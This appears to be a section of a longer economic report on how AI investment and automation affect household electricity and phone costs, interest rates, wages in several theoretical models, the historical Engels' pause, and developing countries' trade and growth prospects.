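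The same problem could spread to Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 data-center projects announced there. In one representative case, these raise residential costs by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. New gas plants near the data centers would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents, while exempting data centers from sharing transmission costs would raise it to 1.87 cents. These are projections for a buildout planned by 2030, and companies may cancel many of the projects.

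In November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted.

### Whether AI investment crowds out homes and factories

An extra $13 a month for electricity and $87 a year for phones cost the PJM household about $240 a year, or 0.3% of average household spending. Higher interest rates could cost some families much more. If AI investment raised mortgage rates by half a percentage point, a household borrowing $300,000 would pay about $1,500 more in interest in the first year.

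Krugman thinks AI investment is the main reason long-term interest rates have soared. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), he argues that when unemployment is low, companies that want to build data centers have to draw money and workers away from other uses. Their borrowing pushes up interest rates, and other companies and home builders invest less.

Higher interest rates affect long-lived investments most. Suppose investors' required return rises from 5% to 7%. An AI chip that loses 30% of its value a year then has to earn 37% of its price annually instead of 35%, or about 6% more. An apartment building that loses 2% a year has to earn 9% instead of 7%, or 29% more. AI companies can therefore keep buying chips at interest rates that stop housing projects.

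Krugman cites a rise in data center construction alongside a fall in construction of housing, offices and factories. Business investment in information technology has also grown as a share of GDP since early 2023, while other investment has shrunk. During the 1990s technology boom, other investment grew too, and he attributes that growth mostly to money from abroad. He finds no comparable inflow now.

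This fits his explanation but does not show how much of the decline AI caused. Inflation and government borrowing can also raise interest rates, and the Federal Reserve raised its own rate in September. Higher rates from any source would hurt home building more than chip purchases, producing a similar pattern.

Krugman predicts slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment, based on estimates in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026). A typical large data center costs $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere, at the US average of about $700,000 in buildings and equipment per worker. Data-center spending is projected to exceed $10 trillion through 2032, and he estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries.

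That estimate depends on what AI investment replaces. Krugman says housing is among the main things being crowded out, and a finished apartment building employs very few people, whereas a factory employs many. Building fewer apartments would therefore hurt households mostly through higher rents. Chips also wear out quickly, so $10 trillion of spending over several years leaves less than $10 trillion of working equipment.

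Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, argues that if data-center construction slowed, workers and money would move to other projects. He therefore disputes the claim that the economy would have grown much less without data centers, which people reach by simply subtracting data-center construction from GDP growth.

His reply is reassuring about a slowdown, but it also supports Krugman's main point. If the electricians and money would otherwise go to building homes, data centers are now holding back home construction. The two arguments conflict only if many people and savings would otherwise be idle, in which case crowding out would be small and a slowdown would do more damage. The shift to housing could also take time, because a chip factory can't switch to making bricks as easily as an electrician can move from data centers to apartments.

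Neither argument shows whether giving up some homes now is worthwhile. Households could end up better off if AI later makes building much cheaper, but Krugman doubts that investors are judging this trade-off well. He points to tax breaks that favor data centers and to the $80 billion Meta spent on its largely abandoned "metaverse".

### Cheaper services that price indexes miss

AI has made some services nearly free. A chatbot can translate a letter, explain a homework problem, draft a complaint to a landlord or write a small program for free or for a modest subscription. Many people used to pay someone for such help or go without it. As AI models get cheaper, companies can afford to offer more of this help.

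Official price indexes record little of this gain because they mostly track what sellers charge for particular goods and services, such as an hour with a tutor or a lawyer's fee for a will. Suppose a family buys four hours of tutoring a month at $50 an hour, then replaces two of them with a free chatbot. The family saves $100 a month. If the tutor then raises the fee to $52 an hour, the index records a 4% price increase.

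To count the family's saving as a price cut, statisticians would have to decide how much of a human lesson the chatbot replaces. Treating the two as equal would overstate the gain for a child who needs a person to keep them working. When families spend less on tutors, the index eventually gives tutoring less weight, but it still does not show that homework help became cheaper.

Software is somewhat easier to measure because price indexes include programs that people buy. Statisticians can record it when a company cuts the price of a photo editor from $100 to $60, but they may have no price cut to record if users instead ask a chatbot to edit their photos for free.

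Price statistics can also understate how much more people have to pay for a cheap phone. When a $150 model disappears and the nearest replacement costs $220, statisticians have to decide how much of the extra $70 reflects better quality. If they attribute $40 to quality, they record a 20% price increase, although a buyer who did not want the improvements has to pay 47% more.

Much of the benefit of free services is consumer surplus, which a household cannot spend on other things. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer may gain a great deal from AI advice but has no legal bill to cut. AI may have lowered the cost of living for people who used to pay for services like legal advice, but the size of that saving cannot be measured from price indexes or examples of free chatbots.

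### Prices while the economy is still building

Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed publication, explains why AI might raise prices before it lowers them. Companies have to pay for data infrastructure and reorganize their work before they become more productive. Suppose a firm spends $10 per customer on adopting AI this year and saves $30 per customer each year from 2028. The investment is very good, but it raises the firm's costs at first. We therefore can't tell from today's prices whether the later savings will arrive.

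IDC expects memory supply to improve only in the second half of 2028, and new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. If cheap phones return after new factories open, the shortage will have been a temporary effect of the AI buildout. Otherwise, AI demand may be growing as fast as memory supply.

Electricity already gives more reason for concern. PJM fell short of its target for reserve capacity by about 210 megawatts in one auction and 6,520 in the next, despite much higher prices, according to Utility Dive. High prices do little to end a shortage if investors doubt they will last, and New Jersey's investigators say that uncertainty about data-center growth and market rules discourages investors from building power plants.

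The railroad boom also used a great deal of capital before it made transport cheap. Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could average about 2.8% of GDP during the current buildout, more than railroad spending at its peak, according to Columbia Business School. Tracks can last for decades, but AI companies have to replace their chips every few years, so they could keep competing with households for memory and electricity even after the buildout slows.

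## How long wages could fall before the gains arrive

An investment boom can leave households worse off for years even if it makes them richer later. In many models of automation, wages also fall at first and recover only after owners have built enough new capital to make workers scarce again. The recovery takes about a decade in some models and several generations in others, and in some it never happens.

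### Ricardo's machine

David Ricardo gave an early example of such a loss in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had long believed that machines help workers by making goods cheaper, but he withdrew that view in the book's third edition. *Technology and Jobs* (Krugman, 2025) dates the change to 1821.

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist starts each year with £13,000 worth of food and other necessities, which he pays out as wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth, and he keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 but has only £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages, so at the old pay he must employ 58% fewer people. The machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to give him the same profit as before.

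The workers in Ricardo's example lose because the capitalist pays for the machine with money that used to employ them. Cheaper goods don't make up for this loss, because the economy now produces half as much of what workers buy. Ricardo accepted that everyone would gain if the machine raised output enough, partly because wages would then buy more. He also expected the harm to be smaller in practice, since inventions arrive gradually and capitalists buy most machines with new savings.

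### When owners buy robots first

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) describes a similar diversion of investment in a modern model. The model economy has two kinds of capital. Robots do the same work as people, while traditional capital, such as buildings, makes both people and robots more productive. Workers spend everything they earn, and only the owners of capital save.

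When robots improve, they compete with workers and push wages down, which raises the return on both robots and traditional capital. At first, owners buy robots instead of investing in traditional capital. In one simulation, the stock of traditional capital shrinks by 4% in five years and takes until year fourteen to recover. Owners then build more of both, and the additional traditional capital raises demand for workers until wages pass their old level.

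Wages fall at the start if

$$\sigma_R > \frac{\sigma_K}{\theta_K},$$

where $\sigma_R$ measures how readily firms replace people with robots, $\sigma_K$ how readily they replace traditional capital with work of either kind, and $\theta_K$ is traditional capital's share of income. With the paper's values of 0.5 for $\sigma_K$ and 0.35 for $\theta_K$, any $\sigma_R$ above about 1.4 is enough.

One version of the model should favor workers, because they can move freely into tasks that robots cannot do. If robots become three times as productive and $\sigma_R$ is 2.5, wages in this version fall by up to 5.3%, stay below their starting level for 27 years and eventually rise to about 20% above it. If $\sigma_R$ is 5, wages fall by up to 20.6%, stay below their starting level for 38 years and eventually rise to 71% above it.

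When robots can replace people more easily, workers wait longer for wage gains but eventually gain more. In the same version of the model, at a $\sigma_R$ of 10, a 50% improvement in robots keeps wages low for 142 years. If robots can replace people perfectly, as under full automation, workers never gain, because adding capital no longer makes people scarce. In the paper's example, wages end up 13.4% lower while owners' income grows without limit.

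Low-skilled workers do much worse when robots replace only them. Their wages fall by 26–56% in the long run while skilled wages rise by 56–157%. Adding a sector that robots cannot enter, such as home nursing, hardly helps, because displaced workers crowd into it and hold down its pay. This conflicts with Benjamin Jones's expectation that spending will shift toward human work and raise its pay. Robots require a great deal of investment, and their owners receive the return on it, whereas the machines in the earlier radio example cost almost nothing, so buyers kept nearly all the savings.

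The value of $\sigma_R$ is largely a guess. Berg and colleagues know of no direct estimate. Fitting their model to US data from 1967 and 2013 gives only about 2.1, which would imply a small fall in wages. The deep losses require AI to replace people much more easily than earlier computers did. Even then, owners could afford to compensate workers. In one simulation where wages slump for twenty years, protecting workers' income would take about a third of the owners' extra income on average, and never more than 2.7% of GDP.

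### When only wage earners save

Wages recover in that model because the people who gain from robots keep investing. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018) assumes the opposite. People work and save when young and live on their savings when old, so all new investment comes out of wages.

Savers can buy robots, which produce goods without any workers, or machines that people use. They divide their money so that both earn the same return. When robots improve, savers buy fewer machines for people, and wages fall. If $\theta$ is what a dollar invested in robots pays back a generation later, and $\epsilon$ is the share of income that machines receive in firms employing people, then

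$$w \propto \theta^{-\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}.$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is one third, young people save 30% of their wages, and the payback on a dollar doubles from $2 to $4. Wages fall by 29%, and so does young people's spending. When they are old, they can spend 41% more because their smaller savings earn a much higher return. By the model's measure of lifetime well-being, this is as bad as spending 13% less at every age. Total output rises by 19% at first, but the next generation saves less out of its lower wages, and output ends up about 3% below where it started.

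Later generations are worse off whenever

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon} > \text{the fraction of wages that young people save}.$$

The only generation sure to gain is the one that earned its wages before the robots improved and collects the higher return on its savings in old age. Sachs and colleagues show that a government could make every generation better off by taxing retired people's capital income and giving the money to the young.

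The permanent loss depends on owners never reinvesting their profits. Berg and colleagues object that most regular wage earners in the US have little left to save. Since rich households own most of the shares and save more of their income, it seems unlikely that lower wages would leave an AI economy short of investment. But investment could shift from workers' machines to robots even if owners did reinvest, and Trammell reached a similar result without assuming that they don't.

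### A race between automation and investment

Even if owners save a lot, machines may learn new tasks faster than anyone can build the capital to use them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Output requires every task, and more of one cannot easily make up for less of another. With the paper's parameters, output is

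$$Y = \frac{0.5}{\dfrac{\Phi^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-\Phi)^2}{L}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the fraction of tasks machines can do, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labor. The economy starts with $\Phi = 0.608$, $K = 4.6$ and $L = 1$.

The formula holds while people are scarce and do only the tasks that machines can't. As machines learn more tasks, workers crowd into fewer and fewer of the others. Eventually some have to do work that machines can also do, and from then on everyone earns only what a unit of capital earns. This happens once $\Phi/(1-\Phi)$ exceeds $K/L$. The table shows the wage this implies, with the starting wage set at 100:

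| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital stays the same | Capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 82% | 36 | 104 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |

If capital stays at its original level, wages have collapsed by the time machines can do 82% of tasks, even though people still do essential work. But if capital has doubled by then, wages are slightly higher than at the start. Once machines can do 90% of tasks, doubling capital is no longer enough to keep wages up.

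In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With these parameters, wages fall by 64% and stay at that level while output grows by 18% a year.

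In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on the many difficult tasks that remain. Wages collapse as in the five-year case, but start to recover around year nine as the capital stock catches up with automation. Partial automation can therefore cause as large a fall in wages as full automation, though the fall is temporary.

The model also implies a speed limit. If some tasks always remain, wages still collapse for good when machines take over more than a certain fraction of the remaining tasks each year. That fraction is

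$$\frac{\text{return on capital after depreciation} - 4\%}{2},$$

where the return is what capital would earn with nearly everything automated. The paper's parameters put this return at 40%, so the limit is 18% of the remaining tasks a year. At a return of 10%, it would be only 3%. The chosen parameters are therefore generous about how fast investment can keep up.

Scarce minerals or land make it harder for wages to keep rising. When a fixed factor like these receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, and labor stops being scarce after 25. This result is closer to Barnett's forecast of falling wages.

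### When lost wages shrink the market

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a slump that could last even though every firm would earn more without it. The paper models a region where service firms, such as law offices and design studios, already use AI. Each firm can keep a full team of specialists who work with AI or replace part of the team with AI. The full team produces better work and earns more per dollar of sales, but the firm has to pay salaries even when business is slow. AI costs money only when the firm uses it, and that money leaves the region.

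For example, a firm with a full team might keep 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and have a payroll of $300,000. If it automates, it keeps 70 cents and its payroll drops to $200,000. The team is worth keeping if sales exceed $500,000. Suppose residents own the firms and spend 70% of their income on local services, while outside clients buy another $205,000 worth from each firm:

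| | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit after automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep their teams | $554,000 | $199,000 | $188,000 |
| All other firms automate | $402,000 | $62,000 | $81,000 |

A firm does best to keep its workers if all the other firms keep theirs. If the others automate, their former employees spend less, and the firm does best to automate too. Every firm is then much poorer, but none can recover by rehiring on its own. Which outcome occurs can depend on what firms expect the others to do.

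Halperin's point that income equals output still holds, because the missing income has gone to the AI supplier outside the region. The story fits a city or a small country better than an economy whose residents own the AI companies and spend the profits at home. It also assumes that wages don't fall far enough to make rehiring attractive. Banerjee and Wang find that the trap persists even as wages fall if people readily leave work when pay drops.

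In this model, workers get no relief from lower prices. Each firm charges as much as it can without losing customers to a basic AI service, and automation does not change that limit after adjusting for quality. In the example, workers' total pay falls by a third, so prices would also have to fall by a third for workers as a group to buy as much as before. Prices might fall by part of that amount if several firms in each trade competed with equally good automated services.

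### What prices would have to do

Most of these models measure wages in units of the economy's average product, so the wage losses already account for lower prices. If automation cuts the money price of that product by 30%, for example, a 20.6% fall in real wages means a 44% fall in money wages. Offsetting the 20.6% loss with the 38% saving from cheap robots in the earlier illustration would therefore count many of the same price cuts twice.

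To make up for the loss, the things workers buy would have to get cheaper relative to the average product by the same percentage that wages have fallen. Housing makes this harder. The last column below assumes that housing takes 43% of spending, as it does for the lowest-income fifth of US households, and gets no cheaper relative to the average product.

| Wage path | Fall in real wage | Time below starting wage | Extra price cut needed on everything except housing |
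|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, $\sigma_R$ = 2.5 | 5.3% | 27 years | 9% |
| Berg and colleagues, $\sigma_R$ = 5 | 20.6% | 38 years | 36% |
| Berg and colleagues, robots replace people perfectly | 13.4% | Permanent | 24% |
| Berg and colleagues, low-skilled workers only | 26–56% | Permanent | 46–98% |
| Sachs and colleagues, payback on robots doubles | 29% | Permanent | 51% |
| *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, burst of automation | 64% | More than 6 years | Impossible |
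| *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, full automation | 64% | Permanent | Impossible |

In the last two rows, a worker could not afford the old basket even if everything except housing were free. The smallest loss looks manageable, but offsetting it would still require food, transport and medicine to get cheaper faster than the things that businesses and rich people buy. AI that mainly lowers the cost of cognitive work would not obviously do that.

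### The Engels' pause

Relative prices seem to have moved against workers during Britain's Industrial Revolution. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

Allen's explanation resembles the model with robots and traditional capital. New technology raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Savings came from property income, so it took decades to build the capital that the new technology required. Once enough capital had accumulated, around the middle of the century, wages rose along with output. Labor's share fell from about 60% to about half and then recovered.

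Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Newer data show that output per worker rose by 38% between 1780 and 1840, while Allen's own cost-of-living index implies that real wages rose by 18%. By these figures, wages would have kept up with output if workers' living costs in 1840 had been about 15% lower, compared with 23% by Allen's figures.

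The two economists also disagree about labor's share because of how they measure prices. To calculate it, Crafts divides money wages by the average price of everything Britain produced, rather than by the cost of what workers bought. He finds that labor's share rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits gained mostly at the expense of land rents. Cotton cloth and other exports were becoming much cheaper, which lowered the average price of British output but helped foreign buyers as well as British workers. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept food expensive until 1846. Workers can thus keep receiving the same share of output while their living costs absorb part of the gain.

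Other estimates suggest that the pause in wage growth was shorter or didn't happen. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages grew 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, a figure Allen finds unconvincing. Humphries and Weisdorf put the growth at 35%. In *Unreal wages?*, they use the pay of workers hired by the year and argue that estimates based on daily wages understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts prefers the lower wage figures but attributes the pause to slow technical progress and a growing population. He calculates that in earlier centuries, population growth this fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

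None of these estimates shows the average real wage falling over the whole period, so during the pause workers mainly missed out on growth. That is milder than what most of the models predict, although wages in particular trades could still have fallen sharply. Krugman thinks Ricardo may have been right about the early 19th century but was clearly too pessimistic about the very long run. The history is also a weak guide to timing, because British output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, while AI could displace workers much faster and make it easier to build new capital.

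### Pay and hiring so far

US workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. Their share was 53.8% at the end of 2025 and 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites a broader Commerce Department measure that suggests 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of US income.

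Most of this decline came before modern AI. Labor's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad among the causes. If labor's share falls from 63.9% to 53.0%, output has to grow by 21% to keep workers' total income from falling. US output has grown by much more than that since 2000.

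The recent slowdown in pay is more worrying for affordability. Real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 1.3% in the year to the end of 2025 and by 0.6% in the year to early 2026, then fell by 0.1% in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity has grown by about 2% a year since late 2019. To keep real pay level over the latest year, consumer prices would have had to rise by 0.1 percentage points less. For pay to keep up with productivity, they would have had to rise by about two points less.

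AI is probably not the main reason pay has been flat for a year. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein points to inflation caused by war, which has outpaced wages. We also can't tell from one year of flat pay whether it reflects a temporary rise in fuel prices or the start of a 27-year slump. Investment supports the pessimists a little more, because the shift toward information technology that Krugman describes closely resembles how owners in the robot model neglect traditional capital at first.

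In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers. This is a difference between groups, not the share of these young people who are out of work. Some may have found jobs in other occupations, perhaps at lower pay.

The Banque de France (October 2026) reports in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true if firms keep their staff but replace fewer of those who leave. If a firm with 100 employees loses ten a year and hires eight replacements instead of ten, its headcount falls by 2% in the first year, while openings fall by 20%.

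If employment in a group falls by 19% and wages stay the same, prices would have to fall by 19% for the group's total pay to buy as much as before. That price drop would make those who kept their jobs better off but do very little for those who were never hired. An applicant who ends up in a job paying $30,000 instead of $50,000 would need prices to fall by 40% to buy as much, and one who finds no work would have no wages to spend.

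## Whether the gains reach countries that own little AI capital

Most people live in countries that own few of the world's data centers and AI companies. They can still gain if AI makes imports cheaper, or if it provides medical advice, teaching and technical help that used to be too scarce or expensive. But many of these countries pay for their imports by selling labor-intensive goods and services, and AI could lower the price of those exports.

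### Advice where experts are scarce

A country can use an AI model without building one, and adapting an open-weight model to local needs costs far less than training a new one. The benefit could be largest where there are few experts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Patients in Kenya often see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead of a physician.

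Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians an AI tool that checks their records and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI took part in the study.

Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may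 therefore have helped a little or not at all.

One reason may be that officers often ignored the AI's advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers fully followed it in only a fifth of cases. The AI itself cost 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify the expense.

The results for teaching are more encouraging. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. In half of the classrooms, pairs of students used Google's AI tutor in about half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

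Stronger students gained most. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. The trial depended on trained teachers, who planned the lessons, and on a tablet or computer for every two students.

Simpler tools can reach more people. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a math tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Students who used it for an hour a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. An AI business mentor in Kenya helped small businesses that were already doing well but hurt weaker ones, whose owners more often followed generic advice that didn't suit them.

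Many people still can't use such services. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, and the AI boom is making phones under $200 scarcer.

### When export earnings fall faster than import prices

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. Suppose a country sells clothing and call-center work abroad and uses the money to import fuel, medicine and machinery. If AI makes its imports 30% cheaper but halves its export earnings, the amount it can import becomes

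$$\frac{1-0.5}{1-0.3} \approx 0.71$$

of what it was, or about 29% less. The country gains from cheaper imports only if its export earnings fall by less than 30%.

People who don't work in export industries can lose too. With half as many dollars coming in, the country's currency loses value. If people keep spending the same amount of local money on imports, the dollar doubles in price. Imports whose dollar price has fallen 30% then cost 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times as much in local money. A farmer who sells only at home and spends 30% of her income on imports would pay 12% more for the same goods if local prices didn't change. Foreign aid, loans or money from relatives abroad could reduce the loss.

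Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how automation could cause such a loss while making the world as a whole richer. In their model, world output is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha},$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. The poor country owns no capital and sells only the products of its labor. Each of its workers earns $(1-\alpha)Y/L$, measured in the goods the country imports, so this figure already accounts for cheaper imports. Automation raises $\alpha$.

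Suppose $\alpha$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and measure capital so that the old and new technologies are equally productive at one unit per worker. If the world has two units per worker, automation increases output by 7% but reduces the poor country's income by 11%. If the world has ten units per worker, output rises by 26% and the poor country's income by 5%. In general, a small increase in $\alpha$ makes the poor country worse off if

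$$\frac{K}{L} < e^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is about 5.3 units per worker when $\alpha$ is 0.4.

These are short-run effects. New investment can eventually leave workers better off, as in Caselli and Manning's model, unless land or natural resources are too scarce. Even a temporary loss could be disastrous for a crowded country that exports manufactured goods to pay for food. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that wages there could fall below subsistence.

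The same mechanism can hurt countries that export raw materials. If AI helps the world use less oil, oil exporters can afford fewer imports.

### What has happened to exports so far

Outsourced office work, which employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines alone, is the export most exposed to AI. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025. In South Asia, the release of ChatGPT reduced job postings by 1.6% overall, with larger declines at firms that serve foreign customers or belong to multinationals. Postings for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20%.

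Some other studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making the outsourced workers more productive, while others find no measurable effect. One platform's figures are also weak evidence about a whole industry, since customers can move their work elsewhere.

Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, but most of that share comes from a few countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia and Vietnam. The AI boom can therefore improve Malaysia's terms of trade while worsening those of the Philippines.

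Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Direct job losses would therefore be limited, but the 4.5% figure understates the risk to a country that relies on those few jobs for foreign currency. Capable robots would threaten many more jobs, because low wages would no longer give poor countries much of an advantage in manufacturing.

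### Growth without scarce labor

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to underused labor. A poor country could quickly make its workers more productive by importing existing machines and methods, while rich countries had to invent new technology to grow. South Korea and other East Asian countries started with cheap, labor-intensive exports and moved on to more complex products.

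If machines can do all the work, a large supply of workers no longer attracts investment. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital their people own at the start. For example, if people in one country own $200,000 of capital each and people in another own $10,000, a 10% return gives each person $20,000 a year in the first country and $1,000 in the second. If people in both countries save half of this income, it grows by 5% a year in both, and people in the first country continue to earn 20 times as much.

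The poorer country still gets richer, and its income from capital doubles about every 14 years. But if its people used to earn $3,000 a year, mostly in wages that have since disappeared, they need more than 22 years to get back to $3,000. They could close the gap with the richer country by saving more, but even if they saved 80% of their income, catching up would take about 106 years.

Foreign investors might build robot factories in poor countries, since they would no longer need skilled workers nearby. That would raise the host country's output, but the profits would go to the foreign owners. Residents would gain mainly through taxes, rent for land and cheaper local products.

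Countries with useful natural resources may be an exception. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of their oil. Trammell and Patel doubt that this can help poor countries catch up in general, because natural resources receive only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's. But a small share could still buy a lot, since 5% of a world economy ten times larger would equal half of today's world income. Resource owners might receive less than that if AI reduced demand for what they sell.

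### Estimates of the gap between countries

Recent forecasts, which mostly cover partial automation, suggest that poor countries will gain less than rich ones. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises annual growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but they would catch up much more slowly. The ratio of an advanced economy's size to a developing one's would take about 56 years to halve at the growth rates with AI, compared with about 25 years without it. Income per person would converge even more slowly where population grows faster than in rich countries.

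About two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains arises because advanced economies use AI more, so faster adoption could help poor countries a great deal. But the calculation adds up task savings within each economy and leaves out falling export prices, so it may be too optimistic about countries that sell outsourced work.

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also estimate in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) that AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. They think better access and preparation would reduce the gap but probably not close it. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (2026), Che, Xin and Yoshida find that reforms to raise productivity and improve workers' skills speed up AI adoption and increase the resulting growth.

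Average growth may also be a poor measure of how most households fare. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) analyze usage data from Anthropic's AI. They find that a small group of professionals generates nearly all of the AI's value in developing economies, while the value is much more widely spread in high-income countries.

UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that without strong policies, AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Both could be right, because people in poor countries can become much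 better off while those in rich countries gain even more.

### Sharing the profits across borders

A US tax on AI profits could pay for checks to Americans, but a call-center worker in Manila would receive nothing unless Congress chose to send money abroad. If her employer replaced her with American AI, the fees it paid for that AI would also leave the Philippines, as in the model where AI is an imported input. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global institution can redistribute these gains between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

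Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing a multinational company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula, so that each country can tax its share. The size of each share depends on what the formula measures. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $100 billion, and a group of poor countries provides 2% of its sales but 20% of its users. At a tax rate of 25%, those countries would collect $500 million if the formula used sales and $5 billion if it used users. Korinek and Stiglitz say that a sales formula would be harder for companies to manipulate but could put developing countries at a disadvantage.

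They also favor a global minimum tax on multinationals, which would discourage countries from competing to offer the lowest rate. That tax alone would not help countries where the companies report no profit.

A poor country could tax foreign-owned robot factories on its territory, but investors might build the next ones elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5% a year, investors who redirect all their new investment need around a decade to have twice as much capital in the lower-tax country. If it earns 100%, they need at most a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think taxing capital heavily would require a global agreement, and they call the hope of redistribution between countries "even more utopian".

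Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a basic income for everyone in the world. Paying a billion people $1 a day would cost $365 billion a year, about half of what the largest US AI companies expect to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Rich countries could afford that, so the main obstacle is that their voters might not agree to it.

Other proposals would lower prices instead of sending money. Developing countries could set up a joint competition authority, since few could restrain a global AI company on their own. They could also grant shorter patents than rich countries do. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this would cost inventors little, because most of their profit comes from rich countries.

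Shorter patents would not make a company publish a model it keeps secret. Open-weight models already give poor countries access without any treaty or transfer, but that access depends on developers continuing to release them. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

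## How much redistribution would be needed and whether it is feasible

A government can tax the owners of AI in its country and pay residents without a treaty. How much it has to collect depends on whether it wants people to be able to afford what they could before or to keep their old share of income.

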